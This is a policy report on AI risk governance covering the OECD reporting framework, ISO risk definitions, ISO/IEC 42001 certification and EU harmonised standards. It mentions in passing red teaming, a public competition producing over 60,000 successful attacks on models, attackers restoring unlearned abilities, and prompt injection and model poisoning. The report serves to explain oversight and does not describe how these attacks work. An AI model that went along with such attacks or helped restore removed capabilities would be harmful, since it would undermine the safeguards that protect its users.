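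Participation has grown from a low base. The OECD's list held 60 reports by 19 November 2026, 25 of them published in 2025 and 35 since the start of October 2026. At least 44 organisations had reported, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Meta or xAI. They also include a preparatory school in Korea, which can take part because the OECD's definition of an "advanced" AI system for this purpose is practically the same as its definition of any AI system.

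The OECD's own analysis of the early reports was fairly positive. Its *How are AI developers managing risks?* covers 20 of them, and its *G7 AI transparency reporting* gives the main findings. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had adopted watermarks or similar technical markers. Several said that preparing a report had improved communication between their engineers, lawyers and executives. They strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty.

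Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They reviewed 24 reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen covered the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Most did not clearly separate what the organisation already did from what it planned to do. Companies described their red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, but rarely gave error rates or other results. These shortcomings were partly due to the questions, many of which took the form "Does your organization do X?" and could be answered with little more than a yes. Developers of the largest models had the most resources to answer in detail, but they sometimes gave the least detail and linked to their published policies instead.

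The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026 (OECD, 2026). Its form is simpler and more structured, with different questions for model developers, application developers and companies that deploy AI, which should make the reports easier to compare. It also takes account of agents. The OECD named 55 organisations that had pledged to complete a report, but only about 20 of them had a new one on the list by 19 November. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI were among those without one. The leaders' texts from the G7 summit at Évian in June did not mention the framework.

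Version 2.0 does not add verification. The OECD does not check reports before publishing them, and a company's right to use the framework's brand does not certify that it follows the code. Being caught in a false answer would embarrass a company, but outsiders seldom have the access needed to expose one.

### One principle, two practices

The early reports show that companies can claim to follow the same principle, transparency, while disclosing information in different ways. OECD found that companies serving consumers tend to publish model cards, which describe what a model does and how well it performs, while companies that sell to other businesses disclose such information mainly in contracts.

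Under the OECD principle, companies should provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context", and two companies can disclose the same information to different audiences and each argue that it complies. Suppose both sell similar models for screening loan applications. One publishes its error rates, including those for the groups on which the model does worst, and can argue that the public has an interest in fair lending. The other gives the same figures only to its client banks, under contracts that forbid them to pass the figures on. It can argue that the banks have to act on the figures and that publishing them would help fraudsters. Either company can have the bank explain to rejected applicants which factors counted against them and how to appeal, as the principle also requires.

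One government could require companies to publish figures on how fairly their models treat applicants, and another could protect the same figures as trade secrets. Both could correctly say that they were implementing the OECD principle. A researcher who wanted to know which of two models is fairer could examine only the one whose figures were public, and a company selling in both countries would still have to comply with two different laws.

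### Whether principles have achieved anything

Critics of principles argue that governments and companies endorse them because doing so requires nothing of them. Corporate behaviour gives this view some support. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. Of the 100 largest, 32 per cent acknowledged none, almost seven years after the OECD Recommendation called for systematic risk management. The study estimated that 62 per cent of the 1,000 largest acknowledged none. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. However, a company may manage a risk without writing about it, and the sample included only listed companies,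 so it missed several leading AI developers.

The usual reply is that principles prepare the way for law by giving everyone the same vocabulary. Saeri and colleagues point to climate reporting, where companies at first described their emissions inconsistently. In 2017 an international task force recommended a common framework, which regulators later built into mandatory standards. The comparison is encouraging, but the best evidence of changed behaviour comes from mandatory reporting. When Britain required listed companies to disclose emissions in their annual reports, the companies cut their emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European peers. Emissions are also far easier to measure than most AI risks.

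The definition of an AI system is better evidence for the reply. Without the OECD text, the EU might well have kept its list of techniques while other countries wrote their own, and a company would have needed a separate legal analysis in each market to find out whether its product counted as AI. Now a company can largely settle that question for Europe and several other places with one analysis. The OECD text saves companies this work even though it is not binding. It doesn't save them the work of finding out what they must do once a law applies, because the OECD principles are compatible with very different duties.

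The Recommendation also defines only five terms: AI system, AI system life cycle, AI actors, AI knowledge and stakeholders. It does not define "risk", which appears throughout the principles, though it gives examples such as harmful bias and threats to safety or privacy. Companies that took part in the first round of Hiroshima reports asked for a common glossary because they were interpreting the reporting questions differently.

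## Risk: one word with different meanings

The OECD principles do not define "risk", and the standards bodies have two conflicting definitions. The broader one, in ISO's *Risk management* guidelines (2018), known as ISO 31000, is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation from what an organisation expected, good or bad, so the chance that a new product will sell better than expected counts as risk, as does the chance that it will sell worse.

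The other definition comes from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, gives committees that write standards guidance on safety. It defines risk as a "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm", so good outcomes do not count. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines risk in almost the same words.

The definitions also differ in whose losses they count. Under ISO 31000, the objectives are those of the organisation managing the risk, so a loss to someone else counts only to the extent that it affects those objectives. They may include customers' welfare, and ISO 31000 advises the organisation to consider its legal obligations and the views of those affected. Under the safety definition, harm to a person counts whether or not it affects the organisation.

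The standards also differ on who decides how much risk is acceptable. Under ISO 31000, the organisation sets its own criteria, which should reflect its values, objectives and resources. Guide 51 refers instead to "tolerable risk", the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". In practice, a regulator or a standards committee has to judge what that level is.

The two definitions do not divide neatly between companies and regulators. OPSS, the British product safety regulator, defines risk by the level of a hazard and the likelihood that it will cause harm. The European Union Agency for Railways also works largely on safety, but its glossary entry *Risk* reproduces the ISO 31000 definition.

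### The steps, as applied to AI

ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, is the international guidance on managing AI risks. CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's standards bodies, adopted it unchanged as *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024). The guidance takes its definition of risk from ISO 31000 and, as OECD explains, follows that document's structure, adding advice on AI where necessary. Some clauses just state that the guidance in ISO 31000 applies. ISO/IEC 23894 also warns that standards define risk in significantly different ways, which often causes confusion. ISO 31000 may itself soon change, since a third edition of *Risk management* is in preparation and ISO closed comments on a committee draft on 1 March 2026.

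An organisation, such as a company that uses an AI tool to screen CVs, begins by listing where it develops or uses AI and setting criteria for judging risks. It then goes through five steps, repeating them as necessary.

1. **Identify.** The company looks for sources of risk, the events they could lead to, and the consequences. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, the standard suggests considering objectives such as fairness, accountability and good training data. It also lists sources of risk, including lack of transparency and technology that is not ready for its intended use, as described by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Here the source might be biased records of past hiring, the event a wrong rejection, and the consequences a lost job and a lawsuit.
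2. **Analyse.** The company estimates how likely and how serious the consequences are, allowing for the possibility that its existing controls fail. It could have recruiters recheck a random sample of rejected CVs.
3. **Evaluate.** It compares the results with the criteria it set at the start. It may then do nothing further, gather more evidence, reconsider its objectives or look for a treatment.
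4. **Treat.** It chooses a response and carries it out. Nemko, a testing and certification firm, summarises the options as changing the system, abandoning a function, sharing the risk with others, or keeping it.
5. **Monitor.** It checks whether the treatment works and whether the risk has changed. ISO/IEC 23894 considers this particularly important for AI because some systems continue to learn in use, and because laws and customers' expectations change quickly.

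The CEN-CENELEC text advises organisations to talk to affected groups and to watch for effects on privacy, employment and human rights. But it describes the task as managing the AI risks to which the organisations themselves are "exposed". A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42005, covers effects on individuals and societies. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* describes it as guidance on impact assessments, which an organisation can integrate into its risk management. The weight given to those effects still depends on the organisation's criteria.

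### The same tool, two answers

Suppose the company receives 50,000 applications a year, and its tool wrongly rejects 500 suitable applicants, or 1 per cent of all applicants. Its lawyers estimate a 2 per cent chance each year that a court will order it to pay one million euros. The company and its figures are invented.

The expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 20,000 euros a year, or 40 euros for each wrong rejection. The company also misses some good candidates, but it has plenty of others, so it leaves them out of the calculation. Recruiters could recheck borderline rejections for 70,000 euros a year. That would catch 300 of the 500 errors and reduce the chance of a judgment to 0.8 per cent. The expected loss would fall to 8,000 euros, so the company would spend 70,000 euros to save 12,000. It has a good financial reason to leave the tool alone, and it can record that decision while following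 ISO 31000 throughout.

A regulator that uses the safety definition starts with the 500 people, who lose their chance of a job whether or not anyone sues. Rechecking would prevent 300 wrong rejections at about 233 euros each, and the regulator may reasonably think a fair chance of a job is worth more than that. It can accept all the company's numbers and still reject its conclusion, because the company's calculation includes harm to applicants only when that harm leads to a court judgment.

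Under ISO 31000, the company could still choose to reduce the risk, because the standard says that the justification for a treatment is broader than economics alone. A company that has made fairness an objective might pay for the rechecking. A smaller company with only 500,000 euros in reserve might also pay for it, because a judgment could bankrupt the company, however low the expected loss. The 500 applicants would be in the same position in either case, but how well a company protected them would depend on its values and its reserves.

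The safety definition of risk also depends on what counts as harm. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A lost job opportunity fits this poorly, so on a strict reading the CV tool poses hardly any risk. The AI Act is broader. Its recitals mention economic and immaterial harm, and it classes tools for filtering job applications as high-risk. Two regulators could therefore use the same formula and still disagree about the tool's risk.

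An average can also hide who bears the harm. Suppose 10,000 of the applicants are over 50 and receive 400 of the 500 wrong rejections. Their error rate is 4 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent for everyone else, so they are 16 times as likely to be wrongly rejected. The overall rate is still 1 per cent. A regulator concerned with discrimination would need the separate rates, and the lawyers would probably need to revise their 2 per cent.

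The regulator might still accept the tool if the alternative were worse. If recruiters working without it had wrongly rejected 1,500 suitable people a year, banning it would triple the number of errors. Guide 51 allows for comparison with similar products, and ISO/IEC 23894 allows for comparison with the system that the AI replaces.

### Treatments that leave the harm as it was

ISO lists seven ways to treat a risk. An organisation can avoid the activity, remove the source of the risk, change its likelihood or change its consequences. It can also share the risk through contracts or insurance, retain it "by informed decision", or increase it to pursue an opportunity. Some of these options would not help the people affected, such as rejected applicants.

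| Treatment | Yearly cost to the company | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the risk | 20,000 euros in expected loss | 500 |
| Insure against the whole judgment | 25,000 euros in premiums | 500 |
| Recheck borderline rejections | 70,000 euros, plus 8,000 in expected loss | 200 |
| Stop using the tool | The cost of recruiters' time | However many the recruiters make |

Insurance costs the company 5,000 euros more than the expected loss, but it replaces a small chance of losing a million euros with a fixed bill. If risk is the effect of uncertainty on the company's objectives, the company has reduced its risk, though the tool still makes the same mistakes.

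Insurance can help applicants indirectly. An insurer might demand an audit or offer a lower premium for a more accurate tool, and applicants who win in court are more likely to be paid. But most people who never get an interview do not know why and will not sue. Insurance can also weaken the incentive to fix the tool, because a company whose policy covers any judgment saves no money by rechecking the tool unless its premium falls.

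Ziosi and colleagues avoid this problem by using the term "risk mitigation" rather than "risk treatment". They use the narrower term to exclude options such as transferring or accepting a risk, which do not themselves reduce harm.

Under Guide 51, designers should give first priority to making the product inherently safe, then to adding guards and protective devices, and last to informing users. For the CV tool, this might mean retraining it on better data, then having recruiters recheck its rejections, and finally warning staff that it makes mistakes. The warning cannot replace the other two measures, because people may ignore it. Guide 51 allows some risk to remain, since no product is free of it, but the remaining risk has to be tolerable by society's standards. Having insurance does not affect whether it is tolerable.

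### Where the steps fail on general-purpose models

The CV tool performs one task, and its owner can count its mistakes. General-purpose models are harder to manage this way. Ziosi and colleagues examined each stage of risk management for problems that nobody has yet solved for the most capable models. They note that existing AI risk standards, including ISO/IEC 23894, mainly address systems built for narrow purposes. Their list of problems is not exhaustive, and they deliberately offer no solutions.

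The difficulties begin before the first step, when an organisation has to define what the system is for. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and what it can do depends partly on how people prompt it and which tools they connect. Guide 51 also requires organisations to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A floor polisher has fairly few foreseeable misuses, but a general-purpose model can be misused in many ways, and Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations do not systematically list them. Responsibility is also unclear when one company builds a model, another fine-tunes it and a third puts it into a product. There is no standard way to record who depends on whom, so each company may assume that another has dealt with a risk.

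Risk analysis for advanced AI lacks failure statistics. Regulators in older industries can set numerical limits. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Developers of frontier models mostly use capability thresholds instead. A capability shows that harm is possible, but the probability of harm also depends on who has access to the model, what they want and what obstacles they face.

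Public databases of AI incidents fill little of this gap. Many rely on voluntary reports, so they may record the failures that attracted the most attention rather than the most common or most serious ones. They also have no data on kinds of disaster that have never happened.

Testing cannot easily replace experience when failures are rare. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that a model fails catastrophically in fewer than one in a million uses would therefore take about three million trials representative of real use. Even that would not cover deliberate misuse, because an attacker searches for a prompt that works rather than picking prompts at random.

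Researchers have begun to build risk estimates from smaller parts. One method that Ziosi and colleagues describe divides a cyberattack into stages and estimates how likely each is to succeed without AI. It then uses test scores to estimate how much a model would help, and combines the results. Researchers have applied it to nine cybersecurity scenarios. The method improves on a bare test score by connecting the model to an actual harm, but it depends on how well test scores predict performance in a real attack, which remains uncertain. ISO 31000 does not require a numerical estimate. It recognises that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify and recommends combining several techniques, so a developer can follow it and still not know how likely a disaster is.

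What a developer learns may also go out of date with the next release. According to CEN-CENELEC's text, historical information about AI can be limited and expectations can change quickly. A new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, and safeguards that worked on the predecessor have no track record on the new model. Even an unchanged model can become more capable when users give it better tools or more computing time than the testers did.

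Many developers deal with this by estimating marginal risk, the difference between a new model's risk and a baseline. The baseline might be the company's previous model or a competitor's current one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise without anyone noticing. If each of ten releases were 10 per cent riskier than the one before, every increase might look acceptable, but the tenth would be about 2.6 times as risky as the original model. A fixed baseline would reveal the total increase, but developers have not agreed on one.

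Evaluation is also difficult because a general-purpose model poses many risks at once. A developer might estimate the expected cost of fraud in euros, but it has no obvious way to add that figure to the harm from discrimination or from helping someone make a biological weapon. In their safety frameworks, companies usually judge each risk separately and rarely explain how to decide whether the total is acceptable.

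Treatment is less dependable too. The nearest equivalent to Guide 51's inherently safe design is to remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that this can work for complex scientific knowledge but not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Developers can also try to make a trained model "unlearn" a dangerous ability, but attackers can often restore it. In one public competition, participants produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. A developer that relies on such safeguards has to estimate how often they will fail, but has little operating experience to base the estimate on.

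## Certifying the organisation: ISO/IEC 42001 and the standards around it

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard. It sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work but does not set a level of performance for any AI system. Several of the largest AI companies advertise certificates for it. A company cannot be certified against ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk, because that document contains no requirements.

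### The committee and its output

Both documents come from SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO/IEC JTC 1. SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs its secretariat. About 40 countries are voting members, including the United States, China, India and Russia. Five working groups write most of the texts, and joint groups with other committees cover software testing, health and functional safety.

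Much of SC 42's output is descriptive or advisory, including the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989, the trustworthiness report TR 24028 and a series on data quality. ISO/IEC 42001 has attracted more commercial interest because companies can be certified against it and show customers the certificate. According to iTeh Standards, European standards bodies adopted it unchanged in March 2026 and required their members in 34 countries to make it a national standard by September. Companies in those countries do not have to use it.

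### One company works through the clauses

Suppose the invented company with the CV-screening tool wants a certificate. The requirements it has to meet fill about 12 pages, in seven clauses.

| Clause | What the company has to do | What this could mean for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Identify who has a stake in its AI and decide what the management system covers | It includes the CV tool but leaves out the marketing department's chatbot |
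| 5. Leadership | Have top managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | The head of recruitment answers for the tool |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and effects on people, choose treatments, set objectives | It sets a target for wrong rejections |
| 7. Support | Provide people, skills and records | It trains the recruiters who use the tool |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments | It reassesses the tool when the supplier retrains it |
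| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit itself, report to top managers | Staff who do not run the tool audit it every year |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and deal with their causes | It finds out why recruiters stopped rechecking rejections |

A company chooses the scope of its AI management system. In ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), a note to the definition of "organization" limits the term to the part of a larger entity within that scope. A certificate can therefore cover one department or product of a company that does riskier work elsewhere.

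The company sets its own criteria for risk assessment, much as it would under ISO 31000. For the impact assessment, it also has to consider what the tool could do to individuals, groups and society, and use the result in its risk assessment. It would now have to record what a wrong rejection means for the 500 applicants, whose losses its earlier calculation mostly ignored. But the standard sets no maximum error rate, so the company could document the harm, decide that rechecking costs too much, and still get its certificate if the decision was lawful and fitted its own policy and criteria.

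ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on when to carry out an impact assessment and what to record about the system, its data, the people it affects, and its foreseeable uses and misuses. A company can pass an audit without using it, but the audit team must collectively know it under ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025).

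An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls, which Mohandas describes as supporting nine objectives. The controls cover areas such as policies, data, suppliers, the system's life cycle and information for users. The company compares its own measures with this list and writes a "statement of applicability", which justifies including or leaving out each control. A company that buys its CV tool, for example, might leave out some controls on developing models. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

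The controls also leave many decisions to the organisation. For example, the organisation decides at which stages of an AI system's life cycle to keep event logs. A small charity and a frontier developer can therefore use the same standard, but their certificates may represent very different amounts of work.

### From Geneva to the company

Anthropic's certificate shows how the parts of the system connect. ISO and IEC published the standard and had no further role. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American body, accredited the certification firm Schellman. Schellman then issued the certificate, which Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025.

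In Britain, UKAS ran a pilot before accrediting anyone to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. Its UKAS update named seven certification bodies in a first group, including Schellman and BSI, and said that 12 more were in a second. UKAS assessors watched audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. BSI (2025) announced on 17 November that it was the first to gain UKAS accreditation, and BSI (2026) reported that by March 2026 it held accreditation from British, Dutch and American bodies. BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) was wrong to call the UKAS decision the world's first accreditation of its kind, because Anthropic had announced its accredited certificate ten months before that decision.

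Accreditation begins with a review of the certification body's documents. India's accreditation board, NABCB, publishes its checklist for this review as the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). For each requirement, the certification body lists which of its documents address it, and the board's assessors mark "yes" or "no" and add comments. The requirements come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and from ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI. ISO/IEC 42006 was published in July 2025, after Anthropic received its certificate.

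Many of the added rules concern independence, because companies normally pay the firms that audit them. A certifier may not advise a client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out the client's internal audits under another name. It may point out possible improvements but may not recommend a particular solution. It also needs insurance or a similar arrangement, in proportion to its clients' turnover, to cover damage from failures in a client's organisation that breach the standard. ISO/IEC 42006 expressly distinguishes this cover from product liability.

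The rules also require each auditor to have a university education or equivalent training, four years' work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year's work related to AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent auditing experience. Lead auditors need experience of AI audits, but for up to two years after the year of publication they can count information security audits instead. If there are signs of serious harm to people, the team as a whole must be able to trace them to the part of the management system that failed.

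One year of AI experience is probably enough to judge whether a bank keeps proper records of a lending model, but it seems too little to judge whether a frontier developer has tested adequately for dangerous capabilities, a question on which specialists disagree. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) doesn't separate these two kinds of client. For BSI's quality-management work, it lists 38 industries and excludes nuclear power generation. For AI, it lists only four roles: developer, provider, user and producer. ISO/IEC 42006 leaves the certifier to define what technical knowledge an audit team needs for a particular client.

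Certifiers may also lack access to confidential material. Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the client will withhold any, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides it needs this material to audit the management system properly, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access. Otherwise, the client may be certified without showing its code. That is reasonable for an audit of management processes, but an auditor who has not seen the code or training data has little independent basis for judging the model.

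### What a buyer can infer

A certificate's scope is the set of products or activities the audit covered. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists two services, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Google's list is broader, with its cloud platform, Workspace office software and the Gemini app. Amazon's AWS named four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. Anthropic lists its certificate on a support page about commercial products, such as its developer interface, and refers readers elsewhere for the consumer versions of Claude.

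A bank that uses Copilot can cite Microsoft's certificate when applying for its own, but it still has to hire an assessor to examine how it uses the product. Microsoft could manage Copilot well while the bank lets staff paste Copilot's output into credit decisions without reading it.

The bank can infer from the certificate that an outside auditor examined a management system and found that it met the standard. Microsoft has an AI policy, people responsible for it, assessments of risk and impact, internal audits and a procedure for correcting failures. This is useful to know because a supplier that cannot list its AI systems, or say who is responsible for them, is unlikely to notice when one goes wrong. The certifier also returns for follow-up audits. AWS had its first in November 2025, a year after announcing its certificate, and reported no findings.

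"No findings" means that the auditors recorded no failures to meet the standard. The models may still have made harmful mistakes, and the standard sets no limit on how often they may do so. Anthropic announced its certificate 21 months before Claude did badly in the October 2026 test of voting advice. An auditor reviewing that result would ask whether Anthropic had a process for finding and correcting such errors. If it did, the company would not lose its certificate because of the error rate alone.

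The models inside a certified product can also change. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that Microsoft obtained recertification for Copilot in 2026, again with no findings, after adding more models to it. A management system is supposed to handle such changes, but a buyer cannot treat the certificate as a test result for the model currently in use.

Certificates are more limited than the advertising suggests. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, so a company may not use it to label a chatbot as safe. It must also identify the version of the statement of applicability on which the auditors relied, and a buyer who wants to know which controls the company left out also needs that statement. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for the software company Automation Anywhere,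 for example, cites version 1.2 and runs for three years. In a certificate for Google under ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, the certifier EY CertifyPoint disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization", citing the limits of sampling.

BSI's announcement, by contrast, presented certification, which BSI sells, as a way for organisations to show that they develop and manage their AI systems "responsibly, transparently, and ethically". The standard supports a weaker claim, that the organisation has a system for pursuing those aims and has largely defined the aims itself.

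### Does certification change performance?

Certifying a process could still improve results indirectly, if better-run companies build better products. ISO 9001, an older management standard, provides some evidence. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not. The adopters went out of business far less often, and the survivors' sales, employment and pay grew faster, but total injury costs did not fall. Sales may also have grown partly because customers preferred certified suppliers, even if the products were no better.

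The evidence on ISO 14001, the environmental standard, is closer to what AI policy needs because it concerns harm to outsiders. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied over 3,000 American facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after accounting for past emissions and the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to join. ISO 14001 sets no emission limits, so a process standard can apparently reduce harm without specifying an outcome.

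That result is encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001, but the conditions differ. All the facilities in the study were already subject to the Clean Air Act and had to report their emissions to the government. Managers could therefore measure their progress, which is much harder with most AI risks. Many countries also have no AI law that sets a minimum beneath the voluntary standard.

ISO/IEC 27001, for information security, is in some ways a better comparison, since it also deals with deliberate attackers. But research on it has focused more on financial results than on breaches, which companies do not always detect or disclose. Higher profits after certification would not show that customers' data was safer.

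The published results on ISO/IEC 42001 are mostly audit outcomes and statements of intent. In a BSI survey from October 2025, 26 per cent of business leaders said their organisation was taking steps to align with the standard, which is a much weaker claim than holding a certificate. A proper test of certification would compare errors, complaints or incidents at certified companies and similar uncertified ones over several years. There has been little time to do this, since AWS, which describes itself as the first major cloud provider with an accredited certificate, announced it only in November 2024.

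### Who writes the standards

The experts who draft these texts mostly work for companies, universities, government bodies and consultancies, and they need an employer willing to pay for their time. Groups such as Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation can contribute to SC 42 but have no vote. Some participants also have a commercial interest in the result. BSI, for example, represents Britain in ISO and sells certification through a subsidiary.

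China has invested heavily in this work. In November 2026 its market regulator said China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 29 are foundational, covering subjects such as data governance, security and trustworthiness. The other 49 apply to particular sectors, including smart cities and manufacturing, and 15 Chinese technical bodies worked on them. (The regulator gives the same number, 78, for Chinese national standards that it is having translated into 12 languages, but those are a separate set.)

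"Led the development of" covers work at very different stages, as examples from People's Daily Overseas Edition show.

| Stage | Examples of Chinese-led work |
|---|---|
| Published standard | A process for managing data quality; the first part of a series on predictive maintenance; general guidelines for smart water management |
| Approved project | AI in the operation of smart cities, with experts from 16 countries; guidelines for smart warehouses |
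| Proposal | Guidance on the risks of generative AI; security of services that run large language models |

The total of 78 combines published standards, which companies can apply today, with approved projects, which have a committee's support but no final text, and proposals, which other countries can still change or reject. It therefore doesn't show how many Chinese-led standards are in force. It also doesn't measure influence over advanced AI, since a standard for smart water management does little to determine when people should trust a chatbot.

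The two proposals are more relevant. The guidance on generative AI would cover risk analysis, risk treatment and security controls throughout a system's life, in response to problems such as deepfakes and model poisoning. Chinese officials say they developed it with several other countries and call it the first international standards proposal on governing generative AI. An expert at the China Electronics Standardization Institute told the newspaper that Chinese developers could use it directly in product development, content review and model testing. The security proposal deals with attacks on a running service, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model reads, and data leaks between customers. Both subjects need international work, but neither proposal would by itself set an acceptable level of risk.

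China has nearly 400 registered experts in AI work across ISO and IEC. It has 155 registrations in SC 42, which can count the same person more than once. Chinese experts take part in every SC 42 working group and lead two of the five. In a ballot, China has one vote, the same as a small country such as Luxembourg, so these numbers matter less there. They matter most during drafting, when the people who attend meetings and edit the text decide what everyone else will comment on.

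Published Chinese-led standards can gain acceptance abroad. The institute's Fan Kefeng said European bodies had adopted the data-quality process standard and that it had become an important technical reference for assessing compliance with EU AI rules. His second claim needs more support than the first, because European adoption does not by itself give an international standard legal effect under the AI Act.

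### Coordination among ISO, IEC and ITU

Coordination works best where ISO and IEC share a committee. ISO/IEC 42001 uses the same clause numbers and core definitions as other management-system standards, so a company that already follows ISO/IEC 27001 can extend its existing audits and management reviews to AI. Even so, a shared committee does not guarantee consistent terms, since SC 42 has published two definitions of accountability, one in TR 24028 and one in ISO/IEC 22989.

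ITU is not part of that arrangement. ISO, IEC and ITU held an international AI standards summit in Seoul in December 2025 and have built a shared database of AI standards. The database should help regulators check whether a suitable standard already exists and help committees avoid duplicating projects. It can't determine which standard to follow when two conflict, because none of the three organisations can overrule another.

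Some technical cooperation also takes place outside all three. China and Russia have a working group on AI standards and conformity assessment, which is studying methods for testing the abilities of large models. China also discusses regulation and testing with the European committee on AI standards. Methods from these talks could later reach SC 42 as proposals backed by several countries. If they don't, Chinese and Russian testers could share a method that laboratories elsewhere do not use, and a developer would have to test the same model twice.

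## European harmonised standards and their legal effect

The European Commission requests harmonised standards to support particular laws. A company that follows one can benefit from a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat the company as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Following ISO/IEC 42001 gives a company no legal advantage under the EU AI Act, even though European standards bodies have adopted it.

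### From a legal requirement to a presumption

Since 1985, the EU has regulated many products through laws that set "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. The AI Act uses the same method for high-risk AI systems, which include the CV-screening tool in the earlier examples. Most of the duties fall on the "provider", in this case the supplier that sells the tool. Article 15 requires the supplier to design the tool to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure.

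A standard could supply the missing detail. The Commission first sends a formal request to one or more of Europe's three recognised standards organisations. For AI it chose two, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has existed since June 2021. Its working groups write a draft, the public can comment during an "enquiry", and the national bodies vote. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but do not draft or vote.

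The European Commission then checks the finished text against a checklist. It told an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the competence of the company that makes it. If the text passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The presumption begins only when this reference is published, so a company that follows the same text before then does not have it. The European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

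Following a cited standard is voluntary. The supplier of the CV tool could devise its own accuracy test but would have to convince the regulator that the test was good enough. If it used the test in a cited standard, a regulator who thought the tool inaccurate would have to explain why the presumption should not hold.

Harmonised standards can also affect who checks a system. Under Article 43, the provider of a biometric system may assess its own system if it applies harmonised standards in full. Otherwise it needs a "notified body", an outside assessor that a national authority has designated. Providers of hiring tools assess their own systems whether or not they apply the standards, so nobody outside the company has to examine a CV tool before it goes on sale.

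### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

The Commission ruled the existing international standard ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Using it would have saved a lot of time, but the Commission found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in their concepts of risk and the aims of their management systems.

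ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the supplier of the CV tool to assess the harm to applicants but lets the supplier decide how much harm to accept.

Article 17 gives the supplier less choice. It requires a quality management system that ensures compliance with the Act and includes procedures for testing, managing data, monitoring the tool after sale and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. JTC 21 wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, to help companies meet these duties.

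| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Managing AI in line with the organisation's own policy and objectives | Meeting regulatory requirements, mainly those of Article 17 |
| Intended users | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Organisations that provide AI systems, mainly high-risk ones |
| Who decides what to protect | Largely the organisation | The EU's legislators |
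| Effect under the AI Act | None | Presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers |

CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* describes EN 18286 as turning legal requirements into processes that others can verify. The standard addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. ANEC, a European consumer group, contributed from the beginning. The official scope, reproduced in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, covers every sector, so suppliers to banks and hospitals can use the same text.

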